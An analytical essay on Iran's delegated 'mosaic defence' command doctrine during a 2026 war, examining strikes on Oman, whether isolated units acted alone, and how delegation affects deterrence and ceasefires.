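On 1 March drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, injuring a foreign worker. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that debris from one also fell near fuel tanks. Oman had been mediating Iran's nuclear talks with the United States, last held three days earlier. Asked that day about attacks on countries like Oman, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that what happened in Oman was "not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general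 instructions given to them in advance (Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026). He added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

Two days later Oman reported that it had intercepted two drones in the southern province of Dhofar and that a third had crashed near the port of Salalah. Iran's General Staff denied that its forces had struck Omani territory, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with Araghchi's answer, in which he accepted that Iranian units had attacked Oman and disputed only who had chosen the target.

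Iran kept firing for almost six weeks while its enemies killed at least 11 senior officials. In April, hours after a ceasefire took effect, Iran launched 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones at the United Arab Emirates, and then more drones at Kuwait.

### Did the doctrine deter the attack?

It did not deter this attack, although information about mosaic defence had been public for more than 15 years. The attackers also knew from their 12-day war with Iran the previous June that it was willing to fight back.

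More certain retaliation deters an attacker only if it would do enough harm. Suppose an attacker values its aims at 100 and expects 40 in harm from conventional retaliation. Raising the chance of retaliation from 60% to 100% raises the expected harm from 24 to 40, so the attacker still gains by attacking. North Korea threatens far greater harm in its nuclear law, so Iran's failure is weak evidence about whether that law can deter.

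A single war also cannot show whether the doctrine prevented earlier ones. An American president might have decided against invading earlier because he expected the provinces to keep fighting, but historians would need records of his discussions to find out. Araghchi publicly invoked mosaic defence after the strikes had begun. By then, his statement could only discourage the attackers from continuing, and the bombing went on for weeks.

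### Did Iran keep the ability to respond?

El País reports that Iran had fired nearly 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles by the time of the ceasefire, despite more than 13,000 American strikes. Its air defences had shot down an American F-15 the week before. Connell told the paper that the strength of provincial command was tangible evidence that the Guards, at least, had operated as the doctrine intended.

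But continued fire does not show how much delegation contributed. Hidden missiles and mobile launchers can survive under any command system. Some central command also survived or soon recovered, since the General Staff was issuing denials on the fourth day of the war. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that by the end of March Ahmad Vahidi had replaced the Guards commander killed in the first strikes. The best evidence for delegation would be a unit that fired while demonstrably cut off from Tehran, because dispersal alone could explain fire from a unit that had received fresh orders.

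### Limiting and ending delegated retaliation

Retaliation can start if only a few commands survive, but a ceasefire requires all of them to stop. Suppose each of Iran's 31 commands has a 10% chance of surviving and firing, independently of the others. The probability that at least one fires is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%. If all 31 survive, and each independently has a 95% chance of receiving a ceasefire order promptly and obeying it, the probability that all of them stop is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. Even at 99% each, it is about 73%.

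These figures would change if the commands shared communications, because a working network might reach all of them and a broken link might cut off several. But in general, making commands more independent makes retaliation more reliable and a ceasefire less reliable.

The launches at the Emirates are consistent with this problem but do not prove it. A ballistic missile crosses the Gulf in minutes, so any that arrived hours into the ceasefire were launched after it began. Some commanders may not have received the ceasefire order, or may have ignored it. Alternatively, the leaders may have wanted one last strike. A salvo of 52 weapons at one country looks more like a planned operation than the error of one isolated crew, but a single provincial command might have been able to organise it.

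The victim of an attack cannot easily tell whether a local commander or the government ordered it, and may resume the war against leaders who were trying to end it. In July the United States attacked Iran over a reported Iranian strike on a merchant ship. Washington could do so without deciding whether a local commander or the government in Tehran had chosen the ship.

When leaders delegate authority, they can set limits that do not depend on later communication. The simplest is a list of forbidden targets. Even units cut off from command could have followed an instruction never to strike Oman, and it would have reduced Iran's military strength very little. If Araghchi described the system accurately, the leaders were still responsible for giving instructions too general to protect Oman, which was mediating for them. His warning to choose targets carefully may have reached only the units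 still in contact.

Letting a provincial commander's authority expire is riskier, because an enemy could keep communications cut until it lapsed. Leaders could let only his permission to attack other countries expire, so that he could always defend his province. They could also broadcast a coded order to stop, which units could receive without transmitting and revealing their positions. The codes and someone authorized to use them would have to survive the attack, and commanders would have to trust that the enemy had not captured the codes.

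They would also have to know whose order counts. Khamenei's son Mojtaba formally succeeded him but has not appeared in public. Infobae's *Irán funciona sin un líder supremo* (2026) describes six men who jointly make the largest decisions, including whether to end or resume the war, but who each keep some autonomy. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a British research institute, says there is no longer a clear final arbiter. *Iran's new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, however, presents the August appointments as a move to unified command. Even if that is the aim, a commander who receives conflicting instructions from two of the six could choose the one he prefers.

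### Whether the units were really independent

Araghchi had an obvious reason to blame isolated units. Iran was firing at neighbours whose help he wanted, and Arab Times notes that his explanation could serve as an excuse and ease their anger. A well-known policy of delegation makes such an excuse believable. Leaders can order an attack, benefit from it and blame a provincial commander, because the victim cannot see the orders that would expose them. The difficulty of observing a commitment weakens deterrence, but in this case it helps leaders deny responsibility.

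A third explanation is that the Guards' central command was in control but ignored the foreign ministry. The Guards held Iran's ballistic missiles and answered only to Khamenei, so Araghchi could not give them orders even before the war. In that case the attack on Oman really was not Araghchi's choice, but mosaic defence had little to do with it. The three explanations predict different evidence.

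| Evidence | Isolated units | Excuse for an order from the leaders | Guards' command ignoring the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from before the war | Allow targets in Oman, or leave the choice open | May forbid them | May forbid them |
| Messages just before the attack | No order to strike Oman | An order that the government knew about | An order from the Guards alone |
| After contact returns | Attacks on Oman stop | Attacks depend on what the leaders want | Attacks continue despite the ministry's objections |

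Launch data would also help. If units in several provinces had fired at Oman at the same moment, isolation would be a poor explanation unless their old instructions set the time. How a government treats the officers responsible is weaker evidence, because it might punish someone to support its excuse or spare a disobedient commander it needed.

The records that would settle the question are not public. Araghchi's account is plausible for the first days of March, because the attackers had just killed much of the high command and he was describing a system that Connell had written about 16 years earlier. Later that month, Iranian officials told reporters that Tehran had not ordered some of the attacks on civilian sites in Oman, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. These officials had the same motive as Araghchi, so their statements add little independent support.

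Isolation is a weaker explanation for what happened in July. Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat on the 11th, and within a day there were reports of Iranian strikes in Oman. By then the Guards had had more than four months, including a ceasefire, to restore contact with their units and forbid such targets. If the reports are accurate, an order from above or a divided leadership is a more likely cause than a commander still acting on instructions from February.
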